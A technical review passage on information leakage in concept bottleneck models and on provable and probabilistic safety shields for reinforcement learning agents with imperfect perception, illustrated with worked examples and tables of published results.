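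"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests the design on two tasks. The first is to grade the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 X-rays, relying on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second is to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, relying on 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape.

There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels and receives g's predictions only after training. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing the error in the answer plus the error in the concepts multiplied by a weight λ.

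| Training | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on the bird task but not on the knee task, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

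The design also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the X-ray, they can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the sequential and joint bird models, the second stage took logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. A logit has no natural value for "yes" or "no", so they used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

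When all the concepts were corrected, the independent models did best, as expected, because their second stage had been trained on true concept labels. One joint knee model, trained with a λ of 0.01 instead of 1, got slightly worse when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. This would be surprising if the second stage used the concepts as their names suggest.

### What 0.51 and 0.55 can tell the next stage

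Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain such failures with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But suppose the first network produces the following values.

| Image | Fur | Tail | A reader sees | Fur minus tail |
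|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.51 | yes, yes | +0.04 |
| Dog | 0.51 | 0.55 | yes, yes | −0.04 |

A second stage that answers "cat" when the difference is positive gets every image right, because the bottleneck's outputs encode the answer in their second decimal place.

Joint training rewards this. A common penalty for a concept is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true value. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.97 for one concept raises its penalty by 0.02. Replacing a coin flip between cat and dog with a certain, correct answer lowers the penalty on the final label by ln 2, or 0.69. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for birds, which would shrink the 0.02 increase to 0.0002.

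Now a person looks at the dog, sees fur, and sets "fur" to 1. The values become 1 and 0.55, and the model changes its correct answer to "cat", even though the person's correction was true. Setting both concepts to 1 produces a tie.

Researchers call this leakage. Concepts are "soft" if the second stage receives numbers and "hard" if it receives only yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer y that the soft concepts ĉ add once the hard concepts c are known:

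I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured here in bits. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft ones leave none. The leakage is therefore one bit, which is all the information needed to tell a cat from a dog.

### Irrelevant concepts that predict the answer

Joint training encourages leakage, but finishing the first network's training before introducing the final task is not enough to prevent it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so anyone given only the correct concept labels could do no better than 50% at guessing whether a digit was odd or even.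 A second network given the first network's soft concepts got 69% right.

This happens because a classifier's output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects roughly where the image lies among all the others. In this experiment, the "is a 4" value correlated (−0.72) with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

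In another test, the concepts had no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labeled the images on one side of each plane "true". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
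| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft values always gave better predictions than the hard, rounded ones, but predictions from the hard values improved too, because a hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers together give a crude description of the image. Rounding therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can reach 75% accuracy, because the two agree and settle the answer half the time, and guessing is right in half of the remaining cases. A jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts scored above 90%, so its two units also carried information about the third. Adding a spare unnamed unit did not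 reliably keep that information out of the named ones. Making the concept values uncorrelated did not help either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong leakage in models trained on the knee X-rays. They jointly trained models with one concept each and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. The error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors given true values, depending on the concept, and from 0.44 to 0.50 for the joint models. The best one-concept joint model, whose single number was supposed to describe one clinical feature, came close to the 0.42 error of a joint model with all ten concepts.

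Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. Their sequential models beat the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by 0.02 to 0.09, but the researchers considered the two about equal and so thought these models did not leak. The differences fit Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training also leaks.

### Whether "wing" depends on the wing

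Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, to check which parts of a photograph a concept depends on. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both independent and joint training, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit these models. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), also found that the maps rarely matched what a person would look at. In one example, the bird's eye influenced seemingly unrelated concepts, though one model linked "dagger-shaped bill" to a sensible region.

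The bird labels may explain part of this. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it, including those whose wings were out of sight. The follow-up shows concepts that its models correctly predicted as present although they were not visible in the image. A network can match such labels by recognizing the species and then predicting its usual attributes, whereas it is meant to predict the attributes first and the species from them. The 3% concept error in the first table counts disagreements with these species-level labels, so a network that correctly reported a crow's white wings would be marked wrong.

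### Hard concepts and side channels

Havasi and colleagues tested whether hard concepts stop leakage and what drawbacks they have. Besides the bird images, they used the hospital records of 17,289 patients to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. The 22 concepts were findings such as "severe fever". The score is a sum (severe low blood pressure adds 3 points, a mild fever 1), so the true concepts determine it exactly. They also graded concepts more strictly than Koh and colleagues, counting an image as correct only if every concept was right. The results for birds follow.

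| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the third row identified 82% of the birds but got every attribute right for one bird in a thousand. This does not necessarily contradict the 3.1% average error that Koh and colleagues reported for the same λ. If 112 independent concepts are each right 96.9% of the time, all of them are right in 2.9% of images. A rule that combines many concepts needs all of them to be right, so the average error can be misleading.

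The autoregressive model in the last row predicts the concepts one at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so it can learn that fur and scales do not occur together. It nearly closed the gap in species accuracy, but on the hospital data each pass through the training set took 173 seconds instead of 27. Correcting concepts by hand improved both hard models. The soft sequential and joint models became less accurate with more corrections, and they still made mistakes when given every true concept.

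When the concept list is incomplete, hard concepts limit accuracy, because the missing information has no way through. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital data. An operator can leave it out and get an answer based on the named concepts alone. They also define a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

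which is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means that the side channel adds nothing.

Researchers disagree about whether side channels interfere with correcting concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel would prevent clean correction of a single concept, because the channel might carry the same concept. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections stayed effective, except for a small loss on birds when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites their work for the claim that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and correction. The loss of interpretability is hard to dispute, because the named concepts alone no longer determine the answer when the channel is in use.

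Even the hard models use probabilities when making a prediction. They draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting answers. A concept with a probability of 0.6 is true in about 120 of those draws, so the final answer still depends on the soft value. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared two kinds of averaging on artificial data, using repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. Averaging soft values let information leak. When each prediction was rounded first, accuracy fell to about 50%, the correct level for data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer.

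### Measuring leakage in newer models

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tries to measure leakage directly and reports two quantities for several designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept has about the answer, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on concept-task leakage, while two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108.

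A fourth design, which is energy-based, had a leakage score of 0.002, meaning its concepts contain almost no extra information. But it scored this low only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore means little unless the answer depends on the concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses a test that detects this. The test shuffles the concept labels, which makes the concepts meaningless, and measures how often the model still gets the answer right. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for a set of images with ten classes. A hard model's accuracy fell to about that level. A "label-free" model, whose concept labels come from software instead of people, stayed almost as accurate as before. Supplying the true concepts, which should help, sharply lowered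 its accuracy.

Because labels like the bird attributes are expensive, developers of label-free models instead have a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, judge which concepts apply to each image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared such models with one trained on manual labels. It scored concepts by AUC, which is normally the chance that an image with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. On photographs of celebrities, no model's concept score was above 50%, but all the scores for the final answer exceeded 95%. On birds, one model reached a concept score of 79% and the others did poorly, yet all but one had answer scores of at least 60%, compared with 69% for manual labels. The paper's hypothesis is that a large vocabulary preserves enough information about the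 image whether or not the words fit, much as the random planes did.

The problem of identifiability is whether training data determine the concepts uniquely. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) connects it to the reasoning shortcuts of neurosymbolic programs. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model is also learned, so it could compensate if the first stage swapped two concepts, as SATNet's logic layer could with swapped digits. Accurate concept labels rule out such a swap but not leakage, because concept scores of 0.51 and 0.55 both count as "yes" and the difference between them can still pass extra information to the second stage.

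### What a verifier may conclude from a name

Suppose a car's first network outputs a value for the concept "obstacle ahead", and its second stage brakes when that value exceeds 0.53. A verifier checks the second stage at the hard values 0 and 1. The car brakes at 1 and not at 0, which proves the rule "whenever an obstacle is ahead, brake". On the road, the first network outputs 0.51. The display and the log both show "yes", yet the car does not brake. The proof is correct, but it covers only the inputs 0 and 1, and the second stage almost never receives exactly those.

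One repair is to round the values before they reach the second stage, so that the proof applies to the function that runs. For birds, accuracy fell by about three percentage points with a plain hard model and one with the autoregressive version, compared with the best soft model. The repair must also remove the averaging over 200 draws, or the rule must account for it. If "obstacle ahead" has a probability of 0.6, the car brakes in only 60% of the draws.

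The other repair is to prove the rule for every value that a reader would take as "yes", here everything from 0.5 to 1. This is easy if the second stage is a weighted sum, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, because the worst case for each concept lies at one end of its range. In the example, the proof fails with 0.51 as the counterexample, so the developer finds the fault before anyone drives the car. A leaky model tends to fail such checks, since leakage makes answers change while the hard concepts stay the same. Logits are harder to handle than probabilities because any logit above zero means "yes" and there is no upper limit, so a single weight with the wrong sign can break the rule unless the designer caps the values.

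With either repair, the verifier still has to rely on the first network. Its output is called "obstacle ahead" only because the network was trained on labels with that name. As with the pedestrian classifier, a good test score does not show that the output depends on the obstacle itself.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If only the listed concepts may pass through the bottleneck, a classifier that has no concept for "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles, and few people will want to use it.

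Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird-identification models on only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well, so it is the better choice if only accuracy matters.

Hand correction is a harder test, and Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models with incomplete concepts almost stop responding to it. The proposed remedy adds a training penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts are set to their true values. This pushes the model to keep each concept's own information where a correction can change it and the leaked information where it can't. With the penalty, the previously unresponsive models improved when corrected. After several corrections, the model with 500 unnamed units was more accurate than the low-leakage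 model was with every concept corrected. So leakage does not have to ruin hand correction, at least on images like those in training.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units mattered most to the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, about as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points. This gives a verifier little reassurance, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed units decide many of the answers. A rule about the named concepts would have to hold for every combination of values those 500 units can take. The low-leakage model misidentifies more birds, but its answers depend only on 22 named values, so a verifier can at least state a rule that covers all of its inputs.

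Bottlenecks can reduce the errors a model makes when the data changes. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, such as forest paths, and switched the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. The bottleneck probably did better because many species share a concept like "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training. Its error rate was still more than twice the 19.9% it had on ordinary photographs.

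Leaked information has no such protection. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls the safety worries legitimate but sets them aside because shortcut learning affects neural networks in general. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), tested hand correction on altered images by adding specks of noise to up to 10% of each image and then supplying the true concepts. With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck did as well on the noisy images as on clean ones, because a correction overwrites each value with the same constant whatever the image looks like.

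Concept embedding models, which leak more, did much worse on the noisy images even with every concept corrected. They represent each concept by a list of numbers computed from the image. A correction replaces the list for "no" with the list for "yes", but the noise has distorted both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A plain bottleneck avoids it but is much less accurate when concepts are missing. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, the plain model identified 56.5% of clean images and the embedding model 74.4%.

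Their own design, MixCEM, is meant to combine the benefits of both. It represents each concept by a fixed part plus a part computed from the image. The second part is multiplied by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5 the image-specific part disappears, and at 0.99 about 92% of it remains. MixCEM matched the embedding model on clean bird images and did far better on noisy ones when mistaken concepts were corrected. Without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, and the embedding model's to 24.1%. A radiologist may have time to correct an X-ray reading by hand, but a person can't make such corrections for a car that checks the road ten times a second.

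MixCEM's protection also depends on the network's predictions becoming less confident when an image is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this usually happened when images were noisy. If a prediction is confident and wrong, nearly all the distorted information gets through. The researchers also point out that when an image is so degraded that even an expert cannot recognize a concept, nobody can correct the network's prediction of it, and some of the poisoning may remain.

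## A proved collision guard that sees through an object detector

A concept bottleneck puts no limit on how wrong its concept values can be. Some shield designers assume a limit and build it into the safety rule, so that the rule still protects the real vehicle when the labels are slightly off. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to agents that learn from images. Its system, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), gets the positions of objects from an object detector, a neural network that locates objects in an image. Earlier systems of this kind took the positions from a simulator's internal state.

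### From image to permitted action

At each step, the agent receives the image and proposes an action. The detector turns the same image into a list of object positions, and a monitor checks whether the action is safe given those positions. If it isn't, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen safe action. The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. The agent can still learn to collect rewards from objects the detector ignores, because it receives the whole image.

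The monitor comes from a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The proved formula has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here "ctrl" describes the actions a cautious controller may choose, and "plant" contains the equations of motion. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying "init", then "safe" stays true no matter how many times the controller chooses an action and the system then moves according to "plant". An action passes the monitor if "ctrl" allows it.

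To carry this result over to the running system, Hunt and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The detector reports the position of every safety-relevant object to within a known distance ε.
2. The system starts in a safe state, and after any sequence of safe actions at least one safe action is available.
3. The equations of motion cover everything the environment can do.
4. The description of the controller covers everything the agent does.

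The paper calls these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". Shields in general need assumptions like the last three. The bound ε replaces the assumption of perfect perception with a weaker one, that the detector's error never exceeds ε.

Their Theorem 1 concludes that safe(ψ(s)) holds for every image s along the way, where ψ is the detector. This guarantee concerns the detector's output, much as that of Alshiekh and colleagues concerned labels. Extending it to the real objects requires a safety margin. If "safe" means that the measured gap to an obstacle is larger than ε, and the measurement overestimates the gap by at most ε, then the real gap is larger than zero.

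The proof of Theorem 1 requires the reported positions to change only in ways that the equations of motion allow. It does not use the bound ε. Suppose the detector places a parked car 20 cm farther away in one frame than in the frame before. Both readings may be within ε, but the change is impossible in a model where parked cars stand still. The theorem then no longer applies, unless the model allows such jitter. VSRL builds on an earlier system by Fulton and Platzer, which had a second monitor that compared the observed motion with the model, but VSRL keeps only the monitor for actions.

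### Working the braking rule

The simplest example in the paper is a vehicle on a line that must not hit a stationary obstacle. Each of the two positions may be wrong by ε/2, so the gap between them may be wrong by ε. Let d be the measured gap, v the speed, B the strongest braking, a the proposed acceleration, and T the time until the next decision. The monitor accepts a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

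(As printed, the example has the vehicle driving away from the obstacle, evidently a slip of sign, so d here is the gap ahead.)

The rule follows from school physics. Before the next decision, the vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/(2B). Together, the two distances must be less than d − ε, and multiplying both sides by 2B gives the rule.

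Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², decides every 0.1 seconds, and proposes to hold its speed. The right-hand side is 100 + 5 × 2 = 110, so d − ε must exceed 11 m, which covers 1 m of travel before the next decision and 10 m of braking. If ε is 0.5 m, the monitor accepts only measured gaps above 11.5 m, so a reading of 11.6 m passes. If that reading is off by no more than ε, the real gap is at least 11.1 m, and the vehicle can stop with at least 10 cm to spare.

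Now suppose the detector overstates the gap by 2 m, so the real gap is 9.6 m. The vehicle coasts for 1 m and then brakes as hard as it can over the remaining 8.6 m. It hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8.6), or about 3.7 m/s. Even braking immediately at 9.6 m would have been too late, since stopping takes 10 m. A monitor with correct distances would have intervened earlier.

An engineer could raise ε to 2 m. The monitor would then require 13 m and catch this error, but the vehicle would brake earlier whenever it approached an object. No finite ε helps when the detector misses an object, because the rule then has no d to check. VSRL's detector lists an object only where its score reaches 0.5, so a pedestrian whose highest score is 0.49 is missing from the list, and the monitor lets the vehicle accelerate.

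False alarms also cause problems. If the detector reports a nonexistent object 5 m ahead, even full braking violates the rule, so VSRL has no safe action. The second assumption excludes this stuck state.

### Zero unsafe actions in four small worlds

Hunt and colleagues counted the unsafe actions that VSRL and PPO each took during training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which VSRL also uses underneath its monitor.

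| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's, avoid O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes, which the agent can clean up for more reward. A rule against hitting obstacles prevents this strategy whatever the reward is.

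The detector needed very little labeled data. For each environment, Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. They pasted the objects onto the background in random places, flipped and rotated them, and generated new images for every round of training. This works because the test environments consist of the same few pictures, so there is almost no distribution shift. The zeros in the table are good evidence that the monitor works when the detector does, but they are little help in estimating ε for a camera on a road, or in determining whether such a bound exists.

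Other shields, including those in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate the size of perception errors from data instead of assuming a bound.

### Shields that use the detector's probabilities

A cutoff at 0.5 treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the scores. Its shield is a program in ProbLog, the language behind DeepProbLog, that combines the policy's probability for each action, the sensors' probabilities for facts such as "obstacle in front", and a set of safety rules. In the paper's driving example, the probability of an obstacle in front is 0.8, and accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

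The shield multiplies the probability of each action, π(a), by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = P(safe | a) π(a) / P(safe)

P(safe) is the average safety of the original policy, which is the sum of P(safe | a) π(a) over all actions.

Suppose a policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. There is an obstacle ahead that the agent would hit by going forward, and stopping is always safe.

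| Probability given to the obstacle | P(safe) for "forward" | Chance of going forward | Guard with a cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | stops |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.78 | stops |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | goes forward with probability 0.9 |

The shield makes a crash unlikely when the detector is nearly sure of the obstacle, but it barely changes the policy when the detector gives the obstacle a probability of only 0.2. In the middle row, the probabilistic shield is much more permissive than a simple cutoff. Even in the top row, some risk remains at every step, so a vehicle that stands in front of the obstacle and draws from these probabilities ten times has a 58% chance of going forward at least once.

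Training is meant to reduce that risk. Because ProbLog programs are differentiable, Yang and colleagues can train the policy through the shield, and they add a penalty of −ln P(safe), which grows as the program's computed probability of safety falls. As long as the sensors stay fixed, the policy can lower this penalty only by choosing safer actions. If the same penalty also trained the sensors, training could lower it by making them assign lower probabilities to obstacles, which would be another way of learning the wrong symbols. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the sensors beforehand and then froze them.

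They also prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original one, where safety is calculated from the program's own probabilities. Suppose a policy swerves left or right with equal probability. There is an obstacle on the left and none on the right, but the detector assigns a probability of 0.1 to an obstacle on the left and 0.6 to one on the right. The shield then raises the chance of swerving left from 50% to 69%. The calculated probability of safety rises from 65% to 75%, while the actual probability falls from 50% to 31%.

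### Why calibration matters

The shield's numbers are meaningful only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often the predicate is true. For example, 20% of the scenes in which it gives an obstacle a probability of 0.2 should contain an obstacle.

In the example above, the shielded vehicle goes forward with probability 0.88 in scenes that the detector scores 0.2. If the detector is calibrated, the vehicle crashes in about 18% of those scenes, as the program computes. If obstacles are present in 60% of them, the vehicle crashes in 53%, but the program still computes 18%. A designer who chose the rules or the penalty to keep the risk below 20% would see no sign of the error.

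Calibration makes the computed risk correct on average, but it does not make the risk low. If 2% of all frames contain an obstacle, a network that outputs 0.02 for every frame is perfectly calibrated. A shield that relies on it would lower the chance of going forward from 90% to 89.8%, whether or not there was an obstacle. So the method needs a detector that is both calibrated and able to separate obstacles from clear road. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the data the classifier is run on, so a distribution shift can destroy it.

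Yang and colleagues report that their sensors were more than 99% accurate on 100 validation examples. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff a score falls, not on its exact value. By the rule of three, even 100 examples without an error would only rule out error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Their experiments used simple versions of three games, each in two settings. In one game, the agent collects stars among fires; in another, moving ghosts chase it; in the third, it drives around a track without touching the grass. They compared their method with plain PPO and with a shield that rejects actions after rounding each sensor value to 0 or 1. The table averages the violation scores over all six settings, where 0 means no violations and 1 is the top of each setting's range.

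| Agent | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic shield | 0.34 | 0.33 |

PPO used no safety sensors, so its score is the same in both columns. The probabilistic shield had far fewer violations. Yang and colleagues write that rounding the sensor values harms safety, but neither shield did worse with noisy sensors than with perfect ones. So the probabilistic shield's advantage must come mostly from something else, such as the safety penalty in training.

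Most of the remaining violations seem to come from rules that cover only the next step or two. In the driving game, the rules account for the grass's position but not the car's speed. On one track, the rejecting shield scored 0.84 with perfect sensors, worse than the 0.60 of PPO without a shield. Yang and colleagues call this shield "VSRL", but it used their own short-term rules instead of a proved braking model, so its failures are not evidence against the theorem of Hunt and colleagues.

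Looking further ahead takes much more computation. In the ghost game, the violation score fell from 0.82 with one step of lookahead to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three. But at four steps, the program needed 40 sensors and took 27 seconds to evaluate, compared with 0.01 seconds for one step.

### Shielding whole maneuvers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look ahead with less computation. The agent chooses among options, which are behaviors that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The shield reweights options by the same formula as before, using the probability that a whole option is safe. The paper defines this as the product of the probabilities for the option's steps, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. An option with 20 steps that are each 99% safe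 is 82% safe.

Computing this average would require a model of the environment, so a network called a critic learns it from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate toward the following target:

P(safe) for this step × [chance that the option ends here + chance that it continues × the critic's estimate from here on]

Each P(safe) in the target comes from the one-step shield rather than from actual collisions, so the critic learns how safe the shield estimates an option to be. If the sensors give a pedestrian a probability of 0.01, driving into that pedestrian lowers the estimate by 1%, however often it happens. Small false alarms, however, accumulate along a route. If a sensor gives each of 50 empty cells a 1% chance of containing a pedestrian, the route looks only 61% safe. Multiplying probabilities over many steps therefore requires even better calibration than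 a single step does.

Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On a map where the agent was sometimes forced to repeat its last move, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield, and a critic that learned during the task reduced them by 75%. On a larger map with a military zone, the critic trained in advance brought violations close to zero. These results show the value of looking further ahead. But all the tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the results don't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

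### When the world model is learned too

Every shield so far in this section uses rules or equations that a person wrote. Recent systems learn more of these parts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026), the designer still lists the possible transitions between states, but the system estimates their probabilities as the agent explores. The shield may be conservative at first and adapts as the estimates improve.

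*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents one method at both ends of the range. In exact mode, the method is given all the transition probabilities and the labeling function. The designer divides a total allowed risk, say 5%, among the steps of a run. The shield allows an action only if a backup policy could take over afterward without exceeding that step's share of the risk. A theorem proves that the total chance of a violation then stays within 5%.

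The other version plays video games from their images, including one where a submarine must not run out of oxygen. A neural network learns to predict what will happen next and, through an additional output, to estimate whether the specification has been violated. Goodall and Belardinelli claim safety guarantees for this version only "under correct model calibration". It reduced violations, but a network now produces both the transition probabilities and the labels, which the theorem takes as given.

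Robots that handle objects pose the same problem, because nobody can write down equations for a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of candy without spilling it. A learned world model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how actions change it. A classifier trained on labeled images decides which latent states count as failures. As in the grid example with the drone, the system then looks for states from which every action leads to failure, but here reinforcement learning only approximates the answer. The resulting safety filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would only assure that the robot tries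 to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

That representation can lack the information needed to judge safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with a heat-sensing camera but failed in 85% of trials with an ordinary color camera. A classifier that used only the color images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and overheated wax counted equally.

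In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a color camera predicted a spill probability below 0.2 in more than half of the cases where the robot's next movements caused a spill. Half of the training examples used an empty bottle, so a calibrated forecast for a steep tilt should have been closer to 0.5. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once.

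The camera could not register the danger in these tasks, but it could in a task described by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A ball rolls through a maze with fixed walls and one block that changes position between runs. The block appears in the images, but Mootz and colleagues trained the world model without safety labels, and its latent state did not retain the block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

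This filter nevertheless had a statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets a cutoff from a sample of known cases. They collected the danger scores of 598 hazardous pushes and set the cutoff so that the filter would accept a new hazardous push with a probability of at most 2%.

| Where the safety labels enter | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe pushes refused |
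|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a classifier on top of the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Also in the world model's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| In a separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target, within sampling error. The filter in the top row met it despite missing 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, because most hazards involved the walls and the guarantee applies to the average over all hazards. A stricter cutoff, the standard remedy, would have refused even more safe pushes. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels largely solved the problem. With it, a planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, the same as without any filter, compared with 39% with the filter in the top row. The 2% bound covers only pushes like the random ones in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to pushes chosen by a planner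 for future work.

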